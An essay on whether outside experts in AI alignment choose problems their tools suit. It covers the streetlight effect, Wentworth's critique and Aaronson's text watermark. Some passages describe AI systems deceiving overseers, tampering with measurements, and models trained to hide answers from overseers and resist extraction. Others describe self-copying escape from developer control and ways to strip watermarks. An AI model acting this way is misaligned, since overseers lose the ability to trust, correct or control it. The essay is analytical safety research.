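# The streetlight effect among outside experts entering AI alignment

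## What is the streetlight effect, and what would count as a case of it in alignment?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, and since the 1960s scholars have used the joke to criticise how researchers choose their problems. People now make the same criticism within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, even when the systems become more capable than their overseers. One form of the criticism concerns established physicists, mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or neuroscientists who come to alignment as outside experts and pick problems that their old tools can solve, whether or not a solution would make advanced AI safer.

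People use the metaphor loosely, and in its loosest form it can describe almost any research that someone dislikes. One has to specify what the complaint claims before judging whether it is fair.

### From the joke to the study of research

In the usual version of the story, a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a street lamp. The drunk says he lost them in the park but is looking here because this is where the light is. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the story back to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man who has dropped a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square, and he seems to be sober in the quoted lines. The drunk and the lamppost appear in a 1945 joke dictionary, which another message in the *Joke* thread reproduces.

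The American philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the study of scientific method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He used it partly to criticise his own profession. Philosophers of science had built tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning and debated sentences such as "all crows are black", instead of examining the reasoning that working scientists actually use, which was harder to see. Kaplan thought "the principle of the drunkard's search" had also spoiled much of the effort in behavioural science.

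In the same book, Kaplan describes a related idea, the law of the instrument, which bears more directly on outside experts. He writes that a small boy with a hammer "will find that everything he encounters needs pounding". In the passage, which *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011) transcribes at length, Kaplan is not surprised that scientists formulate problems in ways that require the techniques they are already good at. His example is the selection of trainee pilots. One psychologist will conduct depth interviews, another will use projective tests, and another will run statistics on questionnaires. A fourth will work apart from them on a mathematical model of human learning.

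The drunk searching under the streetlight still knows that he is looking for his keys. Kaplan's psychologists have made a mistake that is harder to notice, because each of them has redescribed the task as one that suits his own methods.

Kaplan did not think the law "wholly pernicious". Borrowing from the philosopher Charles Peirce, he wrote that somebody with an idea should push it as hard as he can and leave others to keep it within proper limits. He objected to people refusing to call anyone else's techniques science. He also thought that training always produces a "trained incapacity", meaning that the better people know how to do something one way, the harder they find it to learn another.

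### What geneticists have measured

Human genetics is a good field for checking whether the streetlight effect occurs in real research, because both genes and the papers about them can be counted. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of human genes and trained a model to predict how many publications each gene had attracted (*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, 2018). Across 12,948 genes, the predicted ranking correlated with the real one at 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model using only 15 features, including gene length and the abundance of the gene's products in various tissues, did nearly as well (0.61). Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods. Early attention also persisted, as the 16% of genes that had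 appeared in print by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Later studies more directly link the attention a gene gets to the tools available for studying it. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) examined which genes scientists mention in a title or abstract after a genome-wide experiment flags them. Of the yes-or-no factors it tested, the most informative was the availability of a plasmid, a ready-made ring of DNA that a laboratory can use to work on the gene. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) finds that attention is still very uneven and that the neglected genes tend to be those that standard methods handle badly.

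Stoeger and colleagues found that popular genes are popular partly because they matter. The most studied genes were about three to five times more likely to show either of two signs of importance, sensitivity to damaging mutations or a link to human traits in genome-wide surveys. But attention differed 13-fold between the least and the most studied genes. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, took the results as evidence that geneticists are "looking under the street light". McManus and colleagues published a critical comment on the study. In their *Reply to “Far away from the lamppost”* (2018), Stoeger and colleagues celebrated biology's past successes but insisted that researchers still need to look more widely.

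The effect can also occur when everyone chooses sensibly. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) model this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, researchers choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds, and everyone sees the first round's results before the second begins. An example with illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper, shows how the effect can arise. Suppose there are five projects and at least as many researchers. Each project has a 60% chance of being a dud worth 0, a 20% chance of being a decent project worth 5, and a 20% chance of being a breakthrough worth 10.

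If the researchers know nothing at the start, they spread out. They find a breakthrough about two times in three, everybody moves to the best project in the second round, and each earns about 11 on average. If they instead learn at the outset that one project pays 5, a researcher who sticks with it earns 10 over the two rounds, while one who explores alone can expect only 9. So everybody sticks with it and earns 10, and nobody finds the breakthrough.

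When Hoelzemann and colleagues ran such a game with human players, revealing a middling project cut the group's earnings by 5% and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Across 3,864 diseases, they found that a major breakthrough after 2000 was 16 percentage points less likely where earlier research had found a promising but second-rate genetic target than where it had found only poor ones.

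In the genetics study, the streetlight is public data about earlier attempts, which every researcher can use. An outside expert entering alignment has training that the rest of the field lacks. The study therefore makes it credible that ease of study can draw research away from what is important, but it doesn't estimate how strongly a physicist's training would do so in alignment. The study's measurement also relied on an agreed list of objects to study, which alignment lacks.

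### Why an expert cannot look up the important problems

Developers train AI systems largely by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, but a system can score well without having learned what its developers wanted. A person can check simple work, but checking gets harder as systems take on tasks that their overseers cannot follow, and a system with the wrong aims might behave well only while somebody is watching. Alignment researchers therefore look for ways to specify what a system should do, to find out what it has actually learned, and to ensure that people can correct or stop it if it has learned the wrong thing.

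Many people in AI alignment call the field pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science rests on a paradigm. A paradigm is a set of accepted achievements from which scientists learn which puzzles remain and what a solution looks like. Before a field has one, rival schools each start from their own foundations. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton.

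A physicist who takes up number theory can be confident that number theorists want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One who takes up alignment will also find lists of open problems, but they reflect their compilers' views of how AI would go wrong. A researcher who expects training to produce systems that deceive their overseers wants tools for reading a network's internal workings. Another, who thinks nobody yet has a sound concept of what it is for a machine to have a goal, wants mathematics. A third expects monitoring and restricted access to remain effective for the next several years, and wants them tested until they fail. As a result, a problem at the top of one list may be missing from another.

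The drunk in the joke knows where he dropped his keys. Gizmodo's *How the streetlight effect keeps scientists in the dark* notes that he also knows the keys exist, whereas scientists can't be sure their answers do. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) argues that searching under the lamp is self-deception if you know your wallet is in the dark alley, but a sensible way to start if you have no idea where it is, provided you are ready to move on to the alley later.

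Most alignment researchers are between those two positions. They don't know where the answer is, but they have views about where it is likely to be, so it is fair to ask whether their choice of problem matches those views.

### A test with three conditions

A charge of streetlighting against a particular researcher should meet all of the following conditions.

- Fit: the researcher chose the problem because familiar tools suited it.
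- Low relevance: solving the problem would do little about the risk that the researcher wants to reduce.
- A better option: the researcher could have chosen something more relevant.

Whether someone chose a problem because it fit their skills depends on their reasons, which are hard to establish from outside. A topologist who does topology in alignment isn't necessarily a case of the streetlight effect. She may have looked at a dozen problems and settled on the one that mattered and also suited her. *The drunk and the lamppost*, a version of the story on a Cambridge University site, advises against choosing a research area "just because" the light is better there, which allows better light to be one reason among others. One way to probe her reasons is to ask whether she would still call the problem important if somebody with quite different training had to solve it.

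We can judge a problem's relevance by supposing that the researcher succeeds completely and asking what would change. The answer should rest on what she could have known when she chose the problem. One objection is that research can prove useful in ways nobody foresaw. As a graduate student, Dunham worked on a group of immune-system genes that included C4, whose role already seemed well established. Nearly 30 years later, another team linked variation in C4 to schizophrenia. This example should make critics slower to call a line of work worthless. But almost any careful research might prove useful in some unforeseen way, so that possibility is no reason to choose a problem that is easier to study over one that is more relevant.

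The test requires a better option so that people aren't condemned for doing what they can. A problem doesn't count as a better option, however important it is, if the researcher would almost certainly get nowhere on it. Career penalties are harder to judge. Stoeger and colleagues suggest that working on little-studied genes may put junior scientists' careers at risk. A young researcher who keeps to well-studied problems for that reason deserves less blame than a professor with a secure post, but the search is just as poorly aimed.

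In genetics, better options exist, since Stoeger and colleagues found neglected genes with strong evidence of medical importance and good prospects for experiment. But a geneticist who spends a career on a famous cancer gene is still working on something that matters, so her work does not meet the test's condition of low relevance. A whole field can therefore be badly skewed even though few of its members meet all three conditions. This means that evidence about the field's overall distribution of effort cannot show that a particular researcher meets them, and that a handful of individual cases is weak evidence about the field.

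### What the test excludes

A researcher who spends five years on a hard problem whose solution would have mattered a great deal, and produces nothing, is not a case of the streetlight effect. She searched in the alley, where the keys were lost, and did not find them. Judging by output gets this backwards, since a person searching under the lamp will usually have more to show.

Basic research is also not a case of the streetlight effect if the researcher can explain how the result could lead to some use. The explanation can involve many steps and may turn out to be wrong, but it must be detailed enough for someone else to identify a step and say why it fails. For example, a researcher could claim that a certain theorem would let developers bound how often a system misbehaves outside its training conditions. That claim is specific enough even if the theorem turns out to be false. "Understanding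 neural networks better must surely help" is too vague, because it would justify any work on neural networks.

Someone new to a field may also take up an easy question to learn the methods or to get a foothold on a harder problem, and this doesn't count as the streetlight effect. It is the legitimate search under the lamp that The Universe of Disco describes, with the same proviso that the researcher moves on. She has to know that the easy question is practice. A decent check is whether she can name the harder problem and say roughly what would make her turn to it. If the practice problem is still her main work several years later, and she has begun to describe it as the real problem, then it does count.

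### Relevant to which risk?

Whether a piece of work is a case of the streetlight effect depends on which risk it is being judged against. A program that recognises cloned voices is plainly useful to a bank whose customers get calls from fake relatives. It does little against an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control, because the problem there is not voice impersonation. The program and the quality of the work are the same in both cases. Watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in AI-generated text, could be judged in the same two ways.

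The test therefore refers to the risk that the researcher wants to reduce. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who accuses most of the field of streetlighting in *The Field of AI Alignment*, judges a problem's relevance by whether it is a plausible bottleneck to humanity's survival. By that standard, the voice detector is almost irrelevant. But a researcher who set out to reduce fraud has not searched in the wrong place. She and Wentworth disagree about which risks deserve the effort, and accusing her of streetlighting does not help settle that disagreement.

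The rule leaves a loophole. A researcher could choose a risk to suit her tools, deciding that fraud worries her most because she knows how to detect it. Or she could start with loss of control, produce something that helps only against fraud, and then claim that fraud was the point all along. Holding people to the risk they named at the start addresses the second move but not the first. A critic who suspects the first will have to argue directly about which risks matter most.

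Researchers who worry about the same risk can still disagree about which problems are relevant to it. Two researchers may both fear losing control of advanced AI but expect it to happen in different ways, and a result that prevents one kind of failure may not prevent the other. Such disagreements will be common in a pre-paradigmatic field. Often the most anyone can say about a problem's relevance is that informed people dispute it. A critic who wants to say more needs to argue for a view of how AI is likely to fail before arguing about why the researcher chose the problem.

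## Why would an able newcomer settle on the wrong problem?

Suppose a critic is right about how AI is likely to fail, and a popular alignment problem is the wrong one to work on. Able people might still spend years on it, and most of the proposed explanations don't depend on laziness or dishonesty.

### Who is left after two rounds of funding

Wentworth's main explanation, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), is about who stays in the field. He imagines two recent computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out when its overseers can't check. Bob spends a few months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she isn't making progress on it, and moves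 to technical governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

This could strongly skew a field. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In each funding round, 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have something to show, and only they continue. After one round, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one.

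| | Hard problem | Easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 5 | 40 | 89% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 32 | 98% |

The ratio of people on the easy problem to people on the hard one grows eightfold with every round, so the starting mix soon matters little. Even if 90 of the 100 had begun on the hard problem, 88% of the survivors would be working on the easy one after two rounds.

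Nobody in this story has made an obvious mistake. Alice was right to stop, and the funders backed the applicants who had results. The calculation doesn't include the importance of either problem, so the numbers would be the same whether the easy problem were worthless or the most important in the field. Crowding around easy problems is therefore no evidence that they are the wrong ones, and Wentworth concedes that under his model they may be the right things to work on.

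Bob isn't clearly a case of the streetlight effect either. He took up debate because it excited him, and as a recent graduate he had few tools to match a problem to. If he stays because results come easily there, that decision looks more like the streetlight effect. But selection could fill a field with easy problems even if everyone in it first chose a problem for good reasons.

The result depends on what funders count as output and how often they review it. Alice learned why ELK is hard, which is useful to the next person who tries it. If funders accepted a careful account of why an approach fails, and half the people on the hard problem could supply one each round, 12 or 13 of them would remain after two rounds, making up 28% of the survivors. If funders instead skipped the first review and, at the second, kept everyone who had produced something by then, the original rates would leave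 an average of nine or ten people on the hard problem instead of 0.5.

Wentworth thinks selection also operates on ideas inside AI companies. In his example, the head of a company wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but he also needs a safety strategy. He meets two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other holds a view that could loosely be read as permitting it. The company adopts a version of the second view that favors racing even more than the thinker's own. A newcomer who joins that company will probably encounter this version as the standard account of the problem, and may choose what to work on based on it.

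### What Carol turned away from

The selection model covers people who try a hard problem and leave. Wentworth thinks many newcomers never try one, and he illustrates this with Carol, who also takes an interest in ELK. Understanding her story requires a fuller account of ELK.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and a machine-learning model that predicts very well what the vault's cameras will see over the next hour. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays where it is, but also if a thief takes it and feeds them a false picture. A model that can predict the footage in both cases may well have information in its internal calculations about which case it is dealing with, and the overseers want it to tell them. ARC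 describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

An obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions using cases where people already know the right answer, but two different ways of answering would do equally well in that training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes them as a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. The two give the same answers as long as people can see what has happened, but different answers when somebody has made the cameras show something false. Overseers most need the truth in those cases, and they can't supply it as a training example.

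ARC looked for a training strategy that would always avoid this, but reported in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it had found a counterexample to every one it had thought of. In each counterexample, the model gives plainly bad answers to straightforward questions "despite knowing better". ARC said these situations may or may not come up in practice.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the difficulty. Roughly, the result applies to any training strategy that does not favor some agents over others when all of them perform well across varied conditions. Such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation instead of an honest one, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Cleaner training data would therefore not be enough by itself. The strategy would also need a basis other than performance for selecting the honest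 agent.

Carol runs into part of this. She notices that tampering can, in extreme cases, make a failure undetectable. If her sensors can't show her a failure, she can't correct it and try again, check whether a proposed fix works, or train against it. She briefly wonders whether one could tackle the problem without relying on accurate sensor feedback at all. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth calls this the first moment she thinks about the real core of ELK. But she sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this retreat "flinching away", and he would say that she is streetlighting at this point.

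On this account, Carol chooses her problem first and justifies it afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version will still make useful marginal progress, or that her work is only meant for near-term AI systems, which will hopefully solve the harder problems themselves. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her act as if it is.

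He offers little evidence for the flinch beyond his own impressions of people in the field. He does mention a workshop on solving levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* at the first attempt, where he says players "apparently" showed the same habit of adding a simplifying assumption very reliably. People who are stuck on a puzzle plausibly do talk themselves into false assumptions. But each level has a known solution, so the organiser can show players afterwards which assumption misled them, and nobody can yet do that for Carol.

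### Easier versions of the same problem

Later research on ELK complicates the stories of both Alice and Carol, because people have found versions of the problem they can make progress on. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides datasets for studying AI systems that interfere with the measurements people use to judge them. Simple detection techniques beat the baselines but left much room for improvement, and according to the paper, datasets closer to real-world tampering still need to be built.

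Wentworth could see this as Carol's claim that an easier version will make marginal progress. But Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 ELK report, helped create two of the techniques. He had described the hard version in detail and published why his own ideas for solving it failed. It is unlikely that an inability to face the hard version explains his interest in the easier one.

Finke and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a more demanding testbed. A model organism here is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it. Finke and Bhatnagar trained models to withhold solutions in a vulnerability-detection task when their overseer seemed not to know the answer, and to cooperate otherwise. The models also had to resist attempts to extract the answer, and to keep their knowledge advantage instead of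 getting worse at the task. The strongest model resisted extraction substantially better than earlier ones while keeping the other two properties.

Finke's affiliations include MATS, a mentored research programme and one of the ways Wentworth imagines Alice entering the field. Someone in Alice's position can now work on ELK and produce models and a dataset that other people can use. But researchers who have trained a model to hide its answers know that it is hiding something, and can score a method by whether it recovers those answers. Carol has no such check when she tries to imagine a solution that doesn't depend on the sensors.

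So selection can operate within ELK as well as between ELK and debate. If funders reward output, more people will work on the testable versions, and a funder who sees only "ELK" on an application won't know which version the applicant means. The testable versions are a useful start if methods that work on planted secrets also work on secrets that nobody planted. If they don't, people could make steady progress on the testbeds for years and be no closer to catching a model that has deceived them.

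### Yudkowsky's harsher version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 38, he argues that the field's most serious problems are beyond its reach, so the people working in it are the ones this didn't deter. He thinks nearly all of them choose problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He asks why they would take on something harder and more unpleasant, and fail at it, if the kind of work they already do also brings in funding.

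Alice left after trying ELK, but the selection Yudkowsky describes begins earlier, when people decide whether to enter the field. Someone who agrees with him about alignment's difficulty has little reason to join, so those who join will tend to be more optimistic than he is, or less troubled by the prospect of working on something that doesn't matter.

Yudkowsky also claims that the field couldn't recognise real progress if it occurred, and he expects that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. If he is right, patient funders would not help much, because they could wait ten years for Alice and still be unable to tell whether she had found anything.

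In most fields, young scientists with a bad theory soon learn from experiments that it is bad, and older colleagues have often warned them already. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment lacks this protection. He thinks many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in systems weak enough to study safely, and the first serious failure may leave nobody alive to learn from it. Someone working on the wrong problem could then get encouraging results until that failure. If he is right about how AI will fail, this explains why the mistake might persist, but a large part of the field doesn't accept his view.

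Item 38 is also an awkward basis for accusing any particular researcher of streetlighting, because the accusation assumes the researcher had a better option. If nobody can make progress on the important problems, no alignment researcher could have done better by choosing one. Yudkowsky would have to say that the researcher should have left technical research altogether, as Alice did. Wentworth avoids this difficulty because he believes some people, most notably physicists, can make progress on the hard problems.

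### What established experts bring with them

Alice and Bob are beginners with no established method and no reputation to lose. A tenured physicist who enters alignment doesn't depend on a six-month grant for her salary, so she can go a while without producing anything, and the selection model should apply to her less. But she is more susceptible than they are to Kaplan's law of the instrument, the habit of framing problems to suit one's own techniques.

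An able newcomer might settle on the wrong problem without shying away from the right one. Suppose a physicist studies phase transitions, abrupt changes such as the freezing of water. She reads that a neural network might acquire aims its developers didn't intend and then conceal them. She asks whether networks change abruptly at some point in training, and how the timing depends on their size. The question is sensible, and her methods can answer it. But a network could acquire concealed aims gradually, or change abruptly in ways unrelated to its aims. When she translated the worry into physics, she left out the concealment, which was the reason to worry.

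Unlike Carol, who saw the hard problem and turned away from it, the physicist may never see it, because by the time she starts work she has already replaced it with a problem she knows how to solve. Wentworth considers it a strength of physicists that they tend to see footholds where others see a blank wall. Sometimes they will be right, since borrowing a method from another subject is a common way to make progress. But a false analogy can feel just as promising at first, so the physicist can't tell from her own confidence whether she has found a foothold.

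Her reputation also pushes her toward problems that fit her existing tools. If she is famous for one method, students and collaborators seek her out for it, and an AI company that recruits her probably wants it too. With an unfamiliar method, her first year's work might be worse than what she could do in a month with her old tools. She could reasonably conclude that she is most useful where those tools apply. That is a good reason to choose one important problem over another, but not to accept the first problem in AI that her tools fit.

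The journals of her home discipline also influence her choice of problem. A referee for a physics journal can check her calculation of when the transition occurs. He probably can't judge whether it has any bearing on concealed aims, and he doesn't need to, because the paper is publishable either way. She can mention AI safety in the introduction without anyone having to check the claim. Her doctoral students, meanwhile, need papers that a physics hiring committee will recognise, and a careful account of why they failed to solve ELK would do little for them. So even if everyone in the group sincerely cares about AI safety, they have more reason to choose the publishable part of the project each time they decide what to do next.

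This argument is based on how academic careers work, not on data about people who have entered alignment. The genetics research gives it some indirect support, since the availability of plasmids helped predict which genes scientists picked out. But those scientists were choosing within their own field, and an expert who has decided to leave hers may care less about what its journals will publish.

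A senior physicist can recognise a well-executed study of a pointless question in physics because she has spent decades among people who argue about which questions are worth asking. She lacks that background in alignment, and the specialists there disagree with each other. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that scientific education leaves most people unprepared to work on pre-paradigmatic puzzles without an authority to supervise them, and he doubts that stars from fields with quick, clear feedback can tell good alignment work from bad. Many scientists begin by solving problems an adviser chose for them. Outstanding success at this is strong evidence of ability, but weaker evidence that they will choose well when nobody can tell them what matters.

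### Would the researchers recognise themselves?

The flinching model attributes thoughts to people who would deny having them, which Wentworth admits and apologises for. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he assumes that most of the field is streetlighting. He doesn't defend this claim there, because answering every researcher's reasons would take hundreds of pages. He refers those who disagree to his own *Why Not Just…* series and to an essay on how various alignment plans miss the hard parts of the problem. Separating the arguments is reasonable, but it means the post explains a pattern without establishing that it exists. Someone who thinks debate addresses a real bottleneck will see nothing in Bob's behaviour that needs explaining.

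The flinching model is also very hard to refute. Wentworth writes that if you argue a flincher out of one rationalisation, they will find another, but a person with several good reasons would also move on to the next one. The accusation is easy to reverse too, because a theorist who dislikes messy experiments could flinch from those and call this a commitment to the core problems. In a later review beneath the post, one reader complained that most of it is someone who likes physics-style approaches objecting to other people's taste, and that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. Another found the flinching model insightful, but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without aiming directly at the big problem.

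Honest disagreement about risk could lead people to the same choices. Debate and ELK both respond to the difficulty of overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers. Suppose Bob thinks that AI systems will be unable to fool a well-organised human judge for some years, and that researchers can use those years to improve debate by trial and error. Choosing to work on debate then follows from his beliefs. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible will think Bob is mistaken about AI, but that doesn't mean he is avoiding the question.

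The same goes for Carol's hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems. This is a strategy that depends on whether those systems can do such research and whether people could trust the results, and we can't settle either question by calling it a rationalisation.

The selection model holds up better against these objections than the flinching model because it assumes nothing about anyone's private motives. It requires only that funders reward visible output and that some problems yield it faster than others. The rival explanations also make different predictions, at least in principle. If short grants explain the choice of problem, people with longer funding should take on harder problems. If researchers choose problems that fit their tools, a physicist and a neuroscientist who fear the same kind of failure should end up on different problems, each close to their old field.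 If researchers are acting on honest views about risk, they should change problems when those views change.

Flinching is the hardest to detect from outside. The sign would be that a researcher keeps the same problem but changes her reasons for choosing it after each sound objection. To judge whether the objections are sound, a critic would have to work through the arguments about the problem itself, which Wentworth left out of his post.

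## Was Scott Aaronson's work at OpenAI a case of it?

Scott Aaronson's reasons for choosing his problems are unusually easy to examine because he explained them in public, both during the work and afterwards. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has spent about 25 years studying what quantum computers can and cannot do. In 2022 he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, where he stayed for two years. His best-known result from that time is a watermark for text written by language models. A critic has dismissed his OpenAI work as streetlight research.

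### How he arrived at the problem

Aaronson had followed the alignment debate since about 2006 without joining it. In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he said he had never thought very powerful AI was impossible, but he hadn't seen an alignment problem he could make progress on. He had given much the same answer when a reader of his blog asked what it would take to make him leave quantum computing. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's safety group, read that exchange and emailed him to say the group had problems for him to work on.

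Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* (December 2025) that the group was most excited about debate. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak checker can get the truth out of a powerful but untrustworthy prover, and the group hoped to do something similar with a person questioning an AI system. Aaronson never got beyond the analogy. The theorems apply to precisely stated mathematical claims, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will do what I want" that precisely. In their weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would encourage Aaronson to continue his current project and then ask him for something even harder, the mathematical definition of goodness.

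Aaronson looked for something smaller. In November 2022, five months into his leave, he told a student audience that he had wanted projects that met three requirements: OpenAI could use the result in current systems, the result addressed a real safety worry, and theoretical computer science could help address it (Aaronson, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*). He had feared that nothing would meet all three. His advice, he told Filan, was to start with a problem that is "more annoying than existential".

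Aaronson got the idea for the watermark partly from trolls who were impersonating people on his blog. Language models would make impersonation much easier, and would also help students cheat and propagandists flood websites with comments. All of these misuses depend on hiding that a machine wrote the text. So he started from a threat and then looked for a technique, although his third requirement had already ruled out any threat that his field couldn't address.

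### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson changed only how that software picks the token. He described the method in words in his 2022 lecture and gave Filan the formula a few months later.

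The software holds a secret key. For each candidate token, it feeds the key, the candidate and the few tokens before it into a function that returns a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them. The software then calculates r^(1/p) for each candidate, where p is the probability the model gave it, and picks the candidate with the highest result.

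Suppose the model gives "hill" a probability of 0.9 and "slope" a probability of 0.1. If r is 0.5 for "hill" and 0.9 for "slope", the results are 0.5^(1/0.9) = 0.46 and 0.9^(1/0.1) = 0.35, so the software picks "hill". If r were 0.95 for "slope", its result would be 0.60 and the software would pick it instead. The software can pick an unlikely token, but usually only when that token's r is close to 1.

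This doesn't distort the model's writing, because each token keeps exactly the probability that the model gave it. The rule works like a lottery in which "hill" has nine tickets and "slope" has one. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the highest number wins, so "hill" wins nine times in ten. The highest of nine random numbers has the same distribution as one random number raised to the power 1/9. The organiser could therefore draw a single r for each word and compare r^(1/9) for "hill" with r for "slope". Raising both to the tenth power doesn't change the winner, and it gives Aaronson's rule, which compares r^(1/0.9) for "hill" with r^(1/0.1) for "slope".

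In general, if the model gives token i probability p_i, that token scores below x with probability x^(p_i). The probability density for token i to score exactly x, with every other token below it, is p_i·x^(p_i − 1) multiplied by x^(1 − p_i), which equals p_i for every x. Adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives p_i, so the rule picks each token with the probability the model gave it. As a side effect, the same prompt produces the same text every time unless the company adds some true randomness.

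To test a text, the company recomputes r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r). It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In text written without the watermark, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text the software has favoured tokens with a high r, so the total is larger.

Suppose the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from. The software then picks whichever has the larger r, and each token adds 1.5 to the total on average. Over 100 tokens, the expected total is 150 with the watermark and 100 without it. The standard deviation without it is 10, so 150 is five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would reach it.

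The signal weakens quickly when the model is surer of what comes next, as the same calculation shows for other pairs of probabilities.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Expected total over 100 watermarked tokens | Tokens needed for a gap of five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 150 | 100 |
| 90% and 10% | 126 | about 380 |
| 99% and 1% | 105 | about 10,700 |

Aaronson proved more generally that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A list of the first 200 prime numbers is almost entirely predictable, so it can hardly carry a watermark. For ordinary text, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in a prototype built by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner.

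Changing a few words won't remove the watermark. In the version Aaronson described, each r depends on a string of only five tokens, so changing one word affects at most five terms of the sum. But a student could ask for an essay in French and put it through a translation program, or have another language model paraphrase it. Aaronson said he didn't know how to defend against either.

### What became of it

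In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future releases and that it might become an industry standard. OpenAI never deployed it. According to Aaronson, the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. He says Google DeepMind has put something "extremely similar" into Gemini as part of its SynthID system. But Google has given few people access to the detector, so the watermark is of limited use to the many colleagues who have begged him for a way to catch cheating students.

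Aaronson had asked for a project that OpenAI could deploy, and it could have deployed this one, so its decision doesn't show that he chose badly. But a safeguard against misuse depends on companies' willingness to adopt it, as he acknowledged to Filan. People can also run their own models without the watermark. The method would therefore work best against people who make little effort, such as a student who pastes in an essay unchanged. A government's propaganda office, one of the threats in the 2022 lecture, would have the resources to paraphrase the text.

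### The charge and the reply

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth looks to physicists for progress on the hard problems. A commenter on the post, who had experience recruiting talented people to the field, objected that this had already been roughly tried with Aaronson and hadn't worked. He thought Aaronson's work at OpenAI hadn't really helped AI safety, and that Aaronson had used techniques from his earlier career to do exactly the kind of streetlight research Wentworth criticises. He admitted that this was perhaps only one case, but considered it one of the most promising attempts.

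In a milder version of this criticism, Aaronson's alignment colleagues tell him that they care about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, and not so much about stopping undergraduates from using ChatGPT for their term papers. Aaronson replied in December 2025 that watermarking raises a deep and general question about whether anyone can stamp an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as its own. His scheme marks the choice of words, so translation defeats it. A mark on the underlying ideas might survive translation, but researchers would first have to define such a mark.

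A reader of that post doubted that watermarks had much practical value. Aaronson answered that identifying AI systems would help prevent them from impersonating people for many harmful purposes, of which academic cheating was the least serious. He conceded that this might be impossible once AI becomes arbitrarily capable, but in that case he wanted a theorem explaining why.

Aaronson raised the general question in the discussion after his 2022 lecture, so he didn't invent it afterwards to justify the project. He pointed out that some novelists couldn't hide their style if they tried, and wondered whether people could build an AI with the same limitation.

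Even a complete answer would do only a little about loss of control. A watermark can show that an AI wrote something, but not whether it is true. Overseers who question a model already know that it wrote the answer, and they need to know whether it is deceiving them. A watermark would help more if an AI posed as a person, such as by emailing an engineer in a manager's name to ask for access. But an AI that had copied itself to another computer could write without Aaronson's watermark, because software outside the model adds it. He told Filan that he didn't know how to build it into the model. His reply therefore establishes a connection to loss of control, but that connection depends on solving problems that he hasn't solved.

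### The verdict depends on the risk

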